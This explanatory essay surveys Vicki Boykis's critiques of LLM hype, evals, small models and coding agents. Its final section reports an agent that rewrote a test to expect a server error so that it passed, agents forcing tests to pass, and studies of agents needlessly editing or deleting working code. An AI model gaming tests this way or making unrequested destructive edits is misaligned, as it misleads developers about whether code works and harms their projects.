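# Vicki Boykis on the hype around large language models, 2023 to 2026

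## Who is Vicki Boykis, and what does she object to in the AI boom?

Vicki Boykis is a machine learning engineer and writer. She builds software that learns patterns from data, mostly for search and recommendations. Since 2023 she has written and spoken against inflated claims for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. She works with these models herself, but she objects to how companies promote them, to the pace at which engineers feel they have to follow each new release, and to products that add chatbots users didn't ask for.

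Boykis originally wanted to be a journalist. In *The best-laid plans*, an autobiographical essay in Increment, she recalls fearing that this would disappoint her family of Soviet-educated developers, engineers and electricians. She became a data analyst and then a machine learning engineer, partly by chance, she writes. In a short biography on her website, she lists work on machine learning and recommendation systems at Comcast, Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), Tumblr and the security firm Duo, and then on language models and the infrastructure that runs them at Mozilla.ai. By April 2026 she was building real-time personalization and search systems at a company called Malachyte, according to a keynote she gave at a machine learning conference in Charlottesville, Virginia, and later posted on her *Tech Blog*.

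Alongside her jobs, Boykis has written a newsletter, Normcore Tech. In its first issue, she offered it as relief from "tweetstorms, hot takes, and clickbait culture". She wrote about AI publicity early on. *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (Boykis, 2019) starts with OpenAI's announcement of a robot hand that could solve the puzzle, and her admission that she had shared the news after a two-second glance. She revived the newsletter on her own web domain in December 2023.

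Four technical terms recur in her work. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and used to produce text and code. Its context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that it can take into account at once. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, with similar items having similar numbers. A program can compare embeddings to search by meaning and not only by keyword, which engineers call semantic search. A coding agent is an LLM that uses tools to write, run and revise code in a loop. Boykis was working with embeddings some years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and she tends to treat LLMs as the latest in a long series of tools.

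### New tools and the older ideas inside them

She set out that view most fully in a keynote at PyData Amsterdam, a conference for people who do data work, which she published as *Build and keep your context window* (2023). The post carries the date 13 September 2023, and the conference programme puts the talk on the following morning. (In her April 2026 keynote Boykis places it in 2024, when ChatGPT was "about a year and a half" old. It was ten months old.)

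In the talk, Boykis complains that new terms and products reach data engineers faster than they can absorb them, and that everyone talks about a technique they read up on last week as though it were common knowledge. Her example is RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. She argues that engineers who lack the history to put this in perspective either rebuild what already exists or throw away things that work and start "glomming onto hype without substance". She extends the term "context window" to cover a person's own technical and historical knowledge, and advises building one and defending it.

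Boykis illustrates the point with two figures named Piranesi. One is the narrator of Susanna Clarke's novel *Piranesi*, who has lost his memory and lives at the mercy of an endless, flooding house until he learns where he is from his old diary pages. The other is the eighteenth-century artist Giovanni Battista Piranesi, who carefully measured the ruins of Rome and could then invent convincing buildings of his own.

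The technical argument runs through a chain of ideas, each of which she explains by the one before:

1. A hash map stores values under keys, so that a program can go straight to the value it wants. Python programmers know it as a dictionary.
2. A cache keeps results that would be slow or expensive to produce again in fast memory. Boykis reduces it to a dictionary that lives in memory.
3. Attention is the mechanism by which an LLM relates the words of a text to one another. She describes it as a very large and complex hash table that tracks the words and their representations, and so, again, as a dictionary.
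4. The context window depends on attention, because attention is what lets the model hold on to the text in front of it.

Boykis gives a short history of predicting words from their neighbours between her discussions of the cache and attention. A Markov chain chooses the next item using only the current one. For example, E might be followed by A with probability 0.7 and by another E with probability 0.3, regardless of what came before. In 2015 Boykis wrote a Markov chain that produced fake headlines for the technology forum Hacker News, though she admits they were not very good. N-gram models use several previous words instead of one. Word2Vec, which Google researchers introduced in 2013, uses a small neural network. In one version, the training program removes a word from a phrase and the network learns to predict it from the words on either side, producing embeddings in the process. Word2Vec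 works poorly with words outside its vocabulary, words with several meanings, and context that is far away in the text. Attention addressed the problem of distant context.

The chain is a helpful way in for a working programmer, since every step involves looking something up. But a hash map returns the one value stored under an exact key, while attention blends many entries, and training determines what counts as a match. For each token, the model computes a query vector *q* and compares it with a key vector *k* for every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns the scaled scores *q·k* into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Boykis also uses "context window" in two senses, for the few words around a gap in Word2Vec and for all the text that ChatGPT can take in. She grants that LLMs are not Markov chains, and says only that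 they are similar enough for the comparison to matter.

A harder difficulty comes from her own talk, in which she quotes a friend with fifteen years in machine learning. The friend had the context, but after ChatGPT appeared, no longer knew what it meant for the discipline. Experienced people knew the parts of an LLM but could not tell from them how capable a large one would be, and the chain of ideas gives no way to forecast what the next one will do. In 2026 Boykis described the benefit more modestly, saying that to someone who knows how the four ideas fit together, the emergence of LLMs is "not perhaps as surprising".

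Her case is stronger where she shows old knowledge applied to a practical problem. One of her two examples is a data leak at ChatGPT in March 2023. The service kept users' chat histories in Redis, a widely used cache, and reached it through a pool of shared connections. Each connection behaved like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for responses. If a request was cancelled after it had entered the first queue but before its response had left the second, requests and responses on that connection no longer matched, and the next user on it could receive the previous user's data. Some people saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebar. Boykis attributes this to cache invalidation, the old problem of knowing when stored data is no longer valid. The label is loose, since by her own account the fault was in the connections, not in stale entries. But she is still right that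 the most talked-about AI product in the world failed in a component any web engineer would recognise.

In the other example, a small one, she needs a name for the part of a search program that writes a file of embeddings to Redis. EmbeddingsWriter is too narrow if the data changes later, DataWriter is too vague, and VectorPutter is a joke. Then she remembers that Tapestry, a 1992 system that recommended email and newsgroup messages, had an "indexer" for this job. Search engineers have used the word ever since, so anyone who knows the field will immediately understand what the class does.

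She therefore recommends books, ten-year-old papers that are still widely cited, other people's code, conversations at conferences, and building things from scratch. She had despaired at her own pile of unread books until her husband pointed out that their contents overlap, so someone who has learned object-oriented programming in Python can skip half the book on Java. She draws on her own experience and well-chosen cases, but does not test whether historical reading makes better engineers.

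### Vendors as teachers

Marketing also affects the material engineers have for learning the fundamentals. On the project page of *What are embeddings?*, Boykis writes that when she looked for a general text on embeddings, she found only material that was too deep and academic or too shallow, and that the shallow material came from vendors with a product to sell. So she wrote her own, a free text of more than 70 pages, which she says is "not trying to sell you anything except the idea that vectors are cool". (A vector here is a list of numbers.) She compares learning the fundamentals to Picasso's training, since he painted accomplished classical pictures at fifteen, before he rejected the style. An engineer who cannot explain how and why a model turns a word into a set of numbers is left with a black box and cannot build much on it.

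Boykis announced the text to her readers on 7 June 2023. She wrote that she had spent a year reading academic papers early in the morning, before her children woke up, and that it had been rewarding to ignore "the unbearable noise of the LLM hype train". She acknowledged that the text contained no new research.

The same summer, she applied the standard to other people's writing in her *Anti-hype LLM reading list*, which she published on the code-sharing site GitHub as veekaybee. In three lines of rules, she asked for good explanations of how things work and "No hype and no vendor content if possible", and said she was eager for first-hand accounts from people running models in production, that is, in software that real users depend on. "If possible" makes the vendor rule a strong preference rather than a ban, which is sensible because companies employ many of the people who know how the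 systems work. The headings begin with models that predate the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, and continue through attention, training data, fine-tuning, deployment and evaluation. When a reader suggested adding dates to the entries, she replied that she had picked material that would not age.

One exchange under the list shows that Boykis can value an idea even when its reported results are inflated. Researchers had reported that gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, could sort texts into categories surprisingly well. A reader pointed to an analysis which found that the researchers had counted an answer as correct if either of the top two guesses was right, and that the method performed about as well as simple word counts. Boykis replied that she had read it the same way, but still liked the idea as a theoretical approach and as a baseline for judging other methods.

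Another reader complained that the list lacked a good discussion of what does not currently work, and its headings support that complaint. Boykis also does not critique any particular vendor's claims in detail in these texts. She objects to marketing mostly as teaching material. Engineers learn from it what to buy, but not how the product works. Nor does it help them identify the single problem they are trying to solve, a point she argued at greater length in her 2024 talk *Don't worry about LLMs*.

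### Features and content that nobody requested

By 2024 the hype had reached people who don't build software. That April, Meta put an assistant based on its Llama 3 model into the search bars of its apps, and in May Boykis (2024) explained in *We've been put in the vibe space* why this annoyed her. People learn how websites behave and carry those expectations from one site to the next. She calls this the user-site contract and divides it into four situations: search and recommendations, each on shopping and social sites. A shopper who searches types bare keywords, such as a brand, a colour and a size, and wants exactly that item. Someone scrolling a social feed expects posts based on their past behaviour, with little direct control over them; she calls this the vibe space. A Google search falls somewhere between these two, since people use it for both precise and vague questions. Shopping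 recommendations are based on browsing history, and the shopper has little control over them either.

An LLM in the search bar mixes these situations up. People learned from ChatGPT that an open text box will answer anything in ordinary language, and from years of using search boxes to type a few keywords and refine. They also expect loosely related results to be labeled as recommendations. One box now has to satisfy all these habits, and users cannot tell which of them applies. When Boykis opened Instagram to find a video of a trained raven she had seen a couple of weeks earlier, the app displayed an invitation to learn about K-pop. On WhatsApp, she wanted to talk to people without a chatbot in between.

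Boykis resents "being pushed to the middle everywhere", with no choice about it. She does not object to vague searches themselves. She had built Viberary, a semantic search engine that finds books by mood, and she draws on that experience when she says how hard it is to guide a user who can ask for anything. Her evidence is her own irritation as an expert user, without figures on how many people used Meta's assistant or liked it, so it cannot show that the feature failed. Her argument is persuasive as design reasoning. She also expected consumers to be frustrated until companies found narrower uses for LLMs, which she already saw happening in business software.

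Four months later, in *Dead Internet Souls*, Boykis (2024) turned from features to content. She borrows from Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*. Landowners in the Russian empire paid tax on their serfs according to a census taken only every few years, so serfs who had died stayed on the books, and a schemer could buy them. Today's internet, she writes, is full of souls that were never alive: text pasted from LLMs, generated artwork, and bots on social networks that real people are leaving for private group chats. When she came online at about twelve, in the mid-1990s, the danger was strangers, and she had prepared her own children for that danger. Now she fears the lack of people more. She describes the risk as "Not 1984, but Brave New World": slop, the common word for careless generated content, could bury everything else by sheer volume.

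Boykis's objection would stand even if every generated post were correct, because she misses having a person at the other end. She doesn't measure how much of the internet is generated, and her remark that people still think much better than machines was about the models of September 2024. She ends the essay by asking people to keep writing under their own names on small sites, where noise makes an original voice easier to notice. In *My Blog AI Policy*, she says that she writes every post herself and uses AI only for minor rewording, tag suggestions and improvements to the site.

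### What the industry rewards

Boykis indirectly addresses why companies would ship features that annoy people in a short post of 6 April 2026, "On Programming Joy and Octocat". Octocat is GitHub's mascot, half cat and half octopus, and some years ago the company put up a web page where anyone can dress one up and send it to friends. Boykis supposes that there was no business reason for the page and that somebody at GitHub just wanted it to exist. She doubts that it could be made now. She describes an industry driven by promotion packets (the files of achievements that employees assemble to get promoted), layoffs, anxiety about AI, and ageing companies' efforts to stay relevant. She writes that GitHub's site keeps going down while the rest of the app is devoted to growing Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant.

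The line about Copilot is a joking complaint, not an assessment of GitHub's priorities. AI is also only part of her explanation for the end of whimsy. She dates it to the end of near-zero interest rates, when money for odd projects became scarce, and she finds a little of the old spirit in an AI product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which shows playful verbs while it works. Still, the post is connected to her irritation at Meta's search bars, because in both cases growth of the AI product comes before what people came for.

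### Alignment and catastrophic risk

All these objections concern how people sell, learn and use current software. Neither in these works nor in her blog posts from January 2025 to April 2026 does Boykis argue about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, or about the chance that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the newsletter issues she sent between April 2024 and June 2026 has a title or opening line about either subject. The "existential angst" she confesses to in her 2026 keynote is about whether machine learning engineering is still a career worth having. The reading list does have a heading for RLHF and DPO, two methods of adjusting a model's answers to human preferences that alignment researchers also study, but the heading appears among the steps of building a model, between pre-training and fine-tuning.

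Boykis has not said here that talk of catastrophe is another kind of marketing, though some other critics of AI hype have. A person could accept everything she writes about vendors, novelty and search bars and still think the long-term dangers are either grave or negligible.

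## Why does she say that LLM products depend on ordinary engineering?

By May 2024 Boykis had worked with LLMs for about a year at Mozilla.ai, on a platform that helps developers evaluate models and choose between them. In her PyCon Italia keynote in Florence, *Don't worry about LLMs*, she said that the systems engineers were building around LLMs were "a lot like the old ones". She wrote in a newsletter summary that getting value out of the models mostly took "good old traditional machine learning and engineering skills" and the ability to focus on a single thing. In the abstract for the talk, which the conference programme listed as *Stay Close to the Metal* (Boykis, 2024), she writes that cloud services and LLMs make developers productive, but that the abstraction also keeps them from thinking clearly about their problems.

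### From a worried CEO to a working prototype

Boykis presents the argument as a parable. The chief executive of a fictional company, Medici Corp, fears being left behind and gives a small team a two-week sprint to add AI to the product. The developers know their industry but not LLMs, and the number of models, platforms and loud opinions overwhelms them. They recover by choosing one task, deciding how to measure it, and reducing each fault to a piece of code small enough to understand.

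Boykis advises a company to choose a task by listing its problems and asking whether machine learning suits any of them. It tends to be suitable when there are too many hand-written rules to maintain. Another rule of thumb she has heard is to look for work that a thousand inexperienced interns could do. Models are better at summarizing, classifying and translating than at open-ended reasoning. The Medici team chooses to detect topics in the company's documents about the art it funds, to see which kinds of art and artist the company favors. The tool is for internal use, and the company's art experts can tell good topics from bad ones.

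She compares this focus to the porters of medieval Barcelona, who carried 40-kilogram stones to the church of Santa Maria del Mar and left the carving to others. She also compares it to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by computing a loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the model is, and moving the weights *w* a small step in the direction that reduces it: *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η sets the size of the step. In her example, a model uses the hours of sunshine to predict how many jars of hazelnut spread a company will make. The loss is the root mean squared error, √(Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)²/*n*), where *y* is the actual number of jars and *ŷ* the predicted number.

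The comparison with gradient descent is only half right, because gradient descent changes all the weights at every step, while Boykis tells the team to change one thing and check the results. Each does use a single measure of success, which for the team should suit the product. Boykis says a bank, for example, shouldn't judge its model by how well it writes poetry.

The Medici team starts its evaluation with what she calls a vibe check. The developers label the topics of some documents by hand, such as the Wikipedia page on Michelangelo, and compare their labels with those from a small model on their own computer. The topic "Renaissance" turns out to be useless because all the company's artists are from that period, and "literature" is not a category of art. They reword the prompt, and if the model knows too little about art, they can train it further on texts about the period. For a more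 systematic score, they turn the human and machine topics into embeddings and compute the cosine similarity, **a·b**/(|**a**||**b**|), which is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Then the prototype fails to start. The team is serving its model with Ray, a framework for running machine learning across many computers, and the possible causes include import paths, conflicting Python packages, code stored on GitHub, and processor settings. The error message points to a standard Python module for importing code. The developers find where Ray calls that module, copy the call into a notebook and run it by itself. Boykis calls this a reprex, short for reproducible example, a term from users of the programming language R. The call fails there too, which rules out Ray's distributed machinery. The cause is the nested import path, so they move the files to the top level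 of the repository. A second error comes from an access token that can't download code from a private repository, and they fix it by using an older type of token.

Neither fault has anything to do with language. A team serving a model that predicts hazelnut spread could have hit both, which supports her claim well. But it is one selected case, and Boykis doesn't identify a real deployment behind the parable, though the debugging reads like first-hand experience. Her advice to prefer simple tasks to reasoning is also dated. *Thoughts on Evals*, an essay by Raindrop, which sells monitoring for AI products, describes agents that search, run code and reason for hours. Boykis herself acknowledges one real difference from older software, which is that an LLM's input and output are both free text. This makes the system much harder to control and evaluate.

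### Live checks or tests before release

She returned to evaluation in September 2025, during a public argument about it. Offline evaluation means testing a model's outputs before release, usually on a fixed set of inputs. Online evaluation means checking what the live product gives its users. In *Walking around the app*, Boykis (2025) says daily testing of live outputs is the minimum for anyone serious about AI features. She calls offline testing "a luxury", to add if the team has the engineers and the tools.

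Walking around the app means using one's own product every day, with curiosity, as a resident walks around a neighborhood and picks up litter. Boykis suggests trying the search bar and the dropdowns, timing the results, and signing up as a new user in New Zealand. She distinguishes this habit, which has no fixed scope, from quality assurance, which happens at the end of a particular code change. It also covers things users never see, such as inconsistent names or a build so slow that the developer gets distracted. She applies the broken windows theory, that visible neglect invites more neglect. She expects a team with this habit to find it easier to set up formal evaluation.

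The wider argument was partly about what "evals" means. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* complains that most people take the word to mean asking one model to judge another, when they need a process. Raindrop counts at least six meanings. Commercial interests were also involved. Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation company Braintrust, had declared that A/B testing, in which two groups of users get different versions, was no longer sufficient and that evals were the future. Raindrop's essay is a reply to him. The harshest attack was hacktrace's *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*. Its author runs a startup that raised money to sell evals, but argues that most teams need logging, quality assurance and taste instead.

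A good reason to put offline evaluation first is that a new prompt may fix one answer and spoil ten others. Someone checking the live product finds the damage only after users have seen it, and can't recheck hundreds of old answers by hand after every edit. With offline evaluation, the team can rerun a saved set of inputs each time. Even Raindrop, which wants customers to rely on monitoring, admits that for its own system, without evals, "it would be impossible to make changes without breaking production".

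The tests also needn't take much work to build. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* that teams rely on people to judge outputs for too long, and can start with a few rough examples. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Ng's test for whether an eval works. If a skilled human judge finds system A much better than system B, the eval should score A much higher, and if the two perform similarly, their scores should be similar. When the scores don't match the judgment, the team fixes the eval, so the first version can be crude.

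Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals with Shreya Shankar, reports spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, according to Willison (2025) in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*. Willison considers a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and those built on guesswork. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how the media-editing company Descript replays real users' projects whenever the model changes, and learns in under six hours how quality, cost, speed and errors have moved.

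A fixed test set covers only the problems somebody has thought of. Raindrop points out that teams usually add a case after finding a failure, while users keep asking for things nobody imagined. It recommends using about 100 cases to catch known faults, then releasing to a small share of users. Tests also become too easy as models improve. In *AI evals are dead. Long live AI evals*, Musing describes spending half a week on a difficult eval that the next model passes at once.

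Both sides of the argument over evals cited Claude Code. Some people called it a successful product that did without evals. *The truth about Claude Code's evals* (2025), a summary of a video reply, says the Claude models behind the product had been tested on many coding benchmarks, so it benefited from offline testing whatever its own team did. But Anthropic later shipped three drops in Claude Code's quality over six weeks that its evals failed to catch, according to daily.dev's *Making AI work through eval hygiene*, a summary of a 2026 InfoWorld article. The summary proposes taking 20 to 50 tests from real failures and blocking any release that scores badly.

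Suppose one answer in 200 is badly wrong. A person who reads 20 live answers a day has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one, and 100 randomly chosen test cases would include one only about 39% of the time. Automatic monitoring of 10,000 answers would include about 50 bad ones, which it could catch if it can recognize them. Saved test cases are poor at discovering rare faults but very good at showing whether a known one has come back.

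Boykis is therefore right about where a team should look first for problems, but her word "luxury" makes keeping what it finds sound harder than it is. Her own parable supports this point, because the Medici developers labeled documents and compared the model's answers before deployment. That is offline evaluation by her 2025 definition, although in 2024 she counted the vibe check as online. The order matters more where a mistake could do serious harm, since a product that gives medical or financial advice shouldn't depend on its users to discover the first failure.

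In August 2026, practitioners still disagreed. Steve (2026), in *Eval Theatre*, contrasted Husain and Shankar's almost canonical advice with that of two practitioners who had worked on more than fifty enterprise AI products and were noticeably less enthusiastic. The loop itself is less controversial. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2025), Goyal recommended applying the same metrics offline and to live data, and using the live results to pick the next test cases.

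### The boat that was a pyramid

Some faults that seem to come from a bad model come from the data. Boykis's best example is Rijksearch, a search engine she built for paintings in the Rijksmuseum, the Dutch national museum in Amsterdam. She described it in her April 2026 keynote. Like Viberary, it lets people search by mood, so a search for "chill dude" returns a painting of a man with a dancing dog.

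Rijksearch has a two-tower architecture. One part of the program turns every item in the collection into an embedding in advance, and the other turns the user's query into an embedding when they search. The program then compares the query's embedding with the stored ones and returns the closest items. The search is fast because the slowest step, embedding the collection, is already done.

When Boykis searched for "boat", every result was the same item, which had a pyramid in it and looked nothing like a boat. She checked the system step by step and ruled out the data structure, the data loading, Google's embedding model, the index and the web server. The cause was her earlier choice of an art category with only 100 artifacts, all of which were about equally similar to the query.

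The search failed because a nearest-neighbor search returns the closest items it has, however poor the match. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the program can't report that the collection contains no boats. A better embedding model might have ranked the 100 artifacts differently, but there would still have been no boats among them. Boykis doesn't give the similarity scores, so it isn't clear how close the artifacts were to one another or why one image filled the page. She looked for the cause with the same method as in the Ray story, ruling out one layer at a time until only the faulty part was left.

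Boykis uses the term "data sense" for the judgement that leads an engineer to suspect the data. Engineers develop it over years of working with missing values, duplicates and titles in the wrong language, all of which are likely in museum records that many people have compiled over a long time. She extends the term to dealing with the unpredictable output of LLMs. The museum publishes metadata for 800,000 objects in an XML format she had never used, and collecting and cleaning the part she wanted took more work than setting up the app. An engineer with data sense would know to count the records in the chosen category, which would have exposed the boat problem in seconds. Boykis doesn't test whether experienced people think of this sooner than beginners or coding agents do, but her example explains well why a wrong answer from an AI product is weak evidence about the AI.

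In *Querying 3 billion vectors* (2026), the problem starts earlier, with the question itself. Boykis had seen an exchange between the Google engineer Jeff Dean and someone who wanted to search three billion vectors, and she tried the search on a small scale. Her first program compared 3,000 document vectors with 1,000 query vectors, each 768 numbers long, one pair at a time, and took 1.99 seconds. Replacing the loops with a single matrix multiplication reduced the time to 0.0107 seconds, more than 180 times faster. Storing each number in 32 bits instead of 64 reduced it further, to 0.0045 seconds.

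The full job would not fit in memory, and before optimizing further, Boykis realized she didn't know whether the person had one query or a thousand, whether the vectors were in memory or on disk, whether the task was really a one-off, or whether they wanted every similarity score or only the best matches. That last choice alone changes the problem substantially. A thousand queries against three billion vectors produce three trillion scores, while the ten best matches for each query come to 10,000 results, and an approximate index can find those without comparing every pair. She concludes that the code is no longer the hardest part of such problems, and that "the hardest one is nailing down the requirements".

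LLMs don't remove that difficulty, and in one respect add to it. Husain (2025), in *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years*, argues that even a perfect model might solve the wrong problem because it can't read the user's mind, and that people need to see a model's behavior before they can specify what they want. This is a reason to look at outputs early, as Boykis recommends, and then write tests for the requirements discovered.

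### A small model for one line of code

A team that has defined its task precisely enough may not need a large model. In *My favorite use-case for AI is writing logs* (2025), Boykis praises a feature of PyCharm, a Python code editor from JetBrains, that completes the line a programmer is typing. She uses it for log statements, the lines of code that print what a program is doing. They are tedious to write because the programmer has to remember variable names and formatting rules while debugging. The model runs on the user's computer, and she likes that it leaves her mostly in control of her code.

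*Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Krylov and colleagues, 2024) is the JetBrains developers' own account of the design. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on 45.5 GB of Python code. The editor gives the model the file's extension and path, along with the code above the cursor. As the model generates tokens, the program tracks several promising continuations, a method called beam search, and considers only those that reach the end of the line. The editor then checks these candidates for errors such as undefined names and shows the best one that passes.

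Boykis gets two details wrong. She gives the model's limit as 384 characters, but Semenkin and colleagues give it as 384 tokens. Their tokenizer can store a common phrase such as "for i in range(" as a single token, so 384 tokens can hold considerably more code than 384 characters. She also says that the search keeps 20 continuations, but 20 is the maximum number of steps.

Her figures for compression are right. At four bytes per parameter, 100 million parameters take up 400 MB. The developers used a technique called quantization to store each parameter in one byte, which shrank the file from almost 400 MB to slightly more than 100 MB. The model lost several percent in quality but ran 1.4 to 2.4 times faster, depending on the processor.

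Much of the product's quality comes from work around the model. Programmers often write code first and import the libraries it needs later, so the developers randomly removed half the import statements from the training files. The product reuses earlier computations in more than 90% of completions. A check for invalid code discards only 1% of valuable suggestions. The developers learned not to rely on offline scores alone. Putting all code into one strict format made the code easier for the model to learn, but the suggestions then clashed with the style of users' projects, so the developers dropped the step.

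In the online test, the JetBrains team compared early-access users who had the feature with others who had only standard single-word completion. The share of code that came from completion was 1.5 times as high with the feature. In a later version of the paper, the shares for Python were 22% with the feature and 17% without it, or about 1.3 times as high. Early-access users may be keener than most. The measure also counts accepted characters, so it doesn't show that anyone finished sooner or made fewer mistakes.

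The result supports Boykis's argument that a small, specialized model can make a good product if the task is narrow and the software can check the answer. But the team didn't test its model against a large general one on the same lines of code. It also warns against ranking such tools by how often users accept suggestions, because the suggestions differ in length. A model limited to one line can't plan a change across many files or explain an unfamiliar data format, which Boykis needed larger models to do when she built Rijksearch. She concludes that there is a place for both small and large models.

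## What does she think is lost when AI writes the code, and is she right?

Boykis is much warier of coding agents, which can write a whole program, than of PyCharm's completion feature, which writes one line. In a keynote and several posts between October 2025 and April 2026, she argues that generated code is mediocre, that agents lack an experienced engineer's feel for a system, and that engineers who hand over the work stop understanding what they run.

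### The average of all public code

In *I want to see the claw* (October 2025), Boykis looks for the mark of mastery in software. The title refers to the mathematician Johann Bernoulli, who set a problem, received an anonymous solution, and recognized Isaac Newton as its author, as one knows a lion by its claw. Boykis finds this mark in Redis, SQLite and cURL, and she learned to value it from colleagues. One of them, an architect who had to copy data out of a live database, spent days on backups and trial runs. He met with the team that owned the database so that his job wouldn't overload it, and afterwards he compared his numbers with the reports that depended on them.

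She thinks generated code can't have this mark because of how models are trained. They learn from public code, which includes excellent answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow but also very confused questions. Their developers then adjust them to human ratings, using metrics she calls arbitrary. She therefore describes the output as a "compressed and weighted average" of everything, with only "a ghost of quality".

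"Average" fairly describes the code a model writes by default, but not quite how the training works. In pre-training, a model learns to minimize −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎), where *x*ₜ is the next token and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it. The best solution gives a probability for every possible next token in that context, and the model picks one of those tokens rather than blending programs together. Careful code in the prompt therefore makes a careful continuation more likely. With an ordinary prompt, the most likely result is still code that follows common habits.

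The claim is weaker for models that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning on whether code works. The model writes many solutions *y* to a task *x*, and a program tests each solution and gives it a reward *R*(*y*), for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then follows the gradient E[*R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*)], where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model writes *y*. This makes passing solutions more likely, however rare they were at first, so the average of the training data doesn't limit how often the model's code is correct. Recent agents are often correct. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on tasks for the web framework Rails. On the Kotlin programming language's own benchmark, the best setup in November 2026 resolved 75.3% of tasks.

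But a reward for passing tests doesn't depend on whether the next person can read and extend the code. Her argument is stronger on this point, and *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark she links to in a later post, measures something close to it. The benchmark has agents build 36 programs in stages, 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent must extend its own earlier code without seeing the tests. For example, a code search tool first handles only Python files, then JavaScript and C++, and finally Go, Rust and Java, so an agent that writes all its code around Python at the start makes the later stages harder.

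The researchers measured structural erosion, their term for the concentration of complexity in a few functions. Each function *f* has a mass of CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*), where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 50%.

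Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written Python repositories. If models produced the average of public code, their code should have been about as good as the code in those repositories, so Boykis was too generous on these measures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the researchers based many of their 137 patterns for wasteful code on what they had seen agents write, and the human repositories weren't solutions to the same tasks.

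Orlanski and colleagues also found large differences between models. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but it rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.76, between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. All these models had plenty of public code to learn from, so the quality of their code must also depend on how their developers train them. When the prompt asked for better code, the agents' code started out cleaner but got worse just as fast.

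Boykis writes that however good the models get, she increasingly wants software with "humans at the wheel", because care for code is care for the people who will use it. This preference is reasonable and doesn't depend on measurements. But it separates the quality of code from the care behind it, whereas in the Newton story Bernoulli could infer the man from the quality of the work. If agents learn to write code as good as Redis, good code will no longer be evidence that anyone cared.

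### A test that expected an error

In *Mechanical sympathy* (April 2026), Boykis turns from the finished code to the decisions behind it. The term comes from motor racing, and in software it means understanding the underlying system well enough to write code that suits it. She argues that coding agents lack this feel, and lists examples from a few weeks of her own work with various projects and providers.

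In one case, a test failed because the program returned 500, the web's code for a server error, instead of 200, the code for success. When she asked the agent to fix the test, it first tried to change the program, then rewrote the test to expect 500. Other agents used type names that Python's developers had deprecated years earlier, or wrote slow loops where a single matrix operation would do. When code was hard to test, they kept trying to force the test to pass and never suggested simplifying the code.

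She links to research with one-line summaries that vary in accuracy. The first, that agents fix code that already works, is right. ETH SRI, a research lab at ETH Zurich, gave agents 235 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but no model did so in much more than half of cases. The full paper, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 200 such tasks and found unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. It counted any change to executable code as a failure, even a harmless one.

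When the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and stop if it was gone, it left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered that to 47.5%. More reasoning made no significant difference. The agents could evidently do the check, but needed to be told that making no change counted as success.

The same instruction made things worse when an earlier fix was wrong and the bug was still there. Even without it, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini made no change in more than 70% of these cases, and with it they changed the code even less often. This suggests the agents had trouble telling working code from broken code and were not just too eager to make changes, which supports Boykis better than her own summary does.

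Newer models still do this. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, a November 2026 paper, agents had to review and fix five changes that were already correct. In 25 runs each, Sonnet 5.5 edited the code every time, while Fable 5.1 edited it 20 times and deleted the new feature the other five. Five changes is a small sample, and the request to "fix" something pushed the agents toward editing. When an external checker first reported that nothing needed correcting, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

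Her second summary, that agents "completely" ignore context files, is wrong. A context file, often named AGENTS.md, tells an agent how to work in a particular project. The study she links, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), found that agents generally follow these instructions. It tested four agents on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new ones from less popular projects. Agents used the packaging tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Boykis complains that agents overlook uv in new projects, and a line in a context file might well solve that.

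Neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on agents' success rate. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 percentage points, and generated files lowered it slightly. Generated files also raised costs by 20% or more, because the agents ran more tests and read more code. Boykis gives the same link for her claim that agents struggle with the nuances of business logic, but the experiments measured whether agents could resolve coding tasks and did not examine business logic separately.

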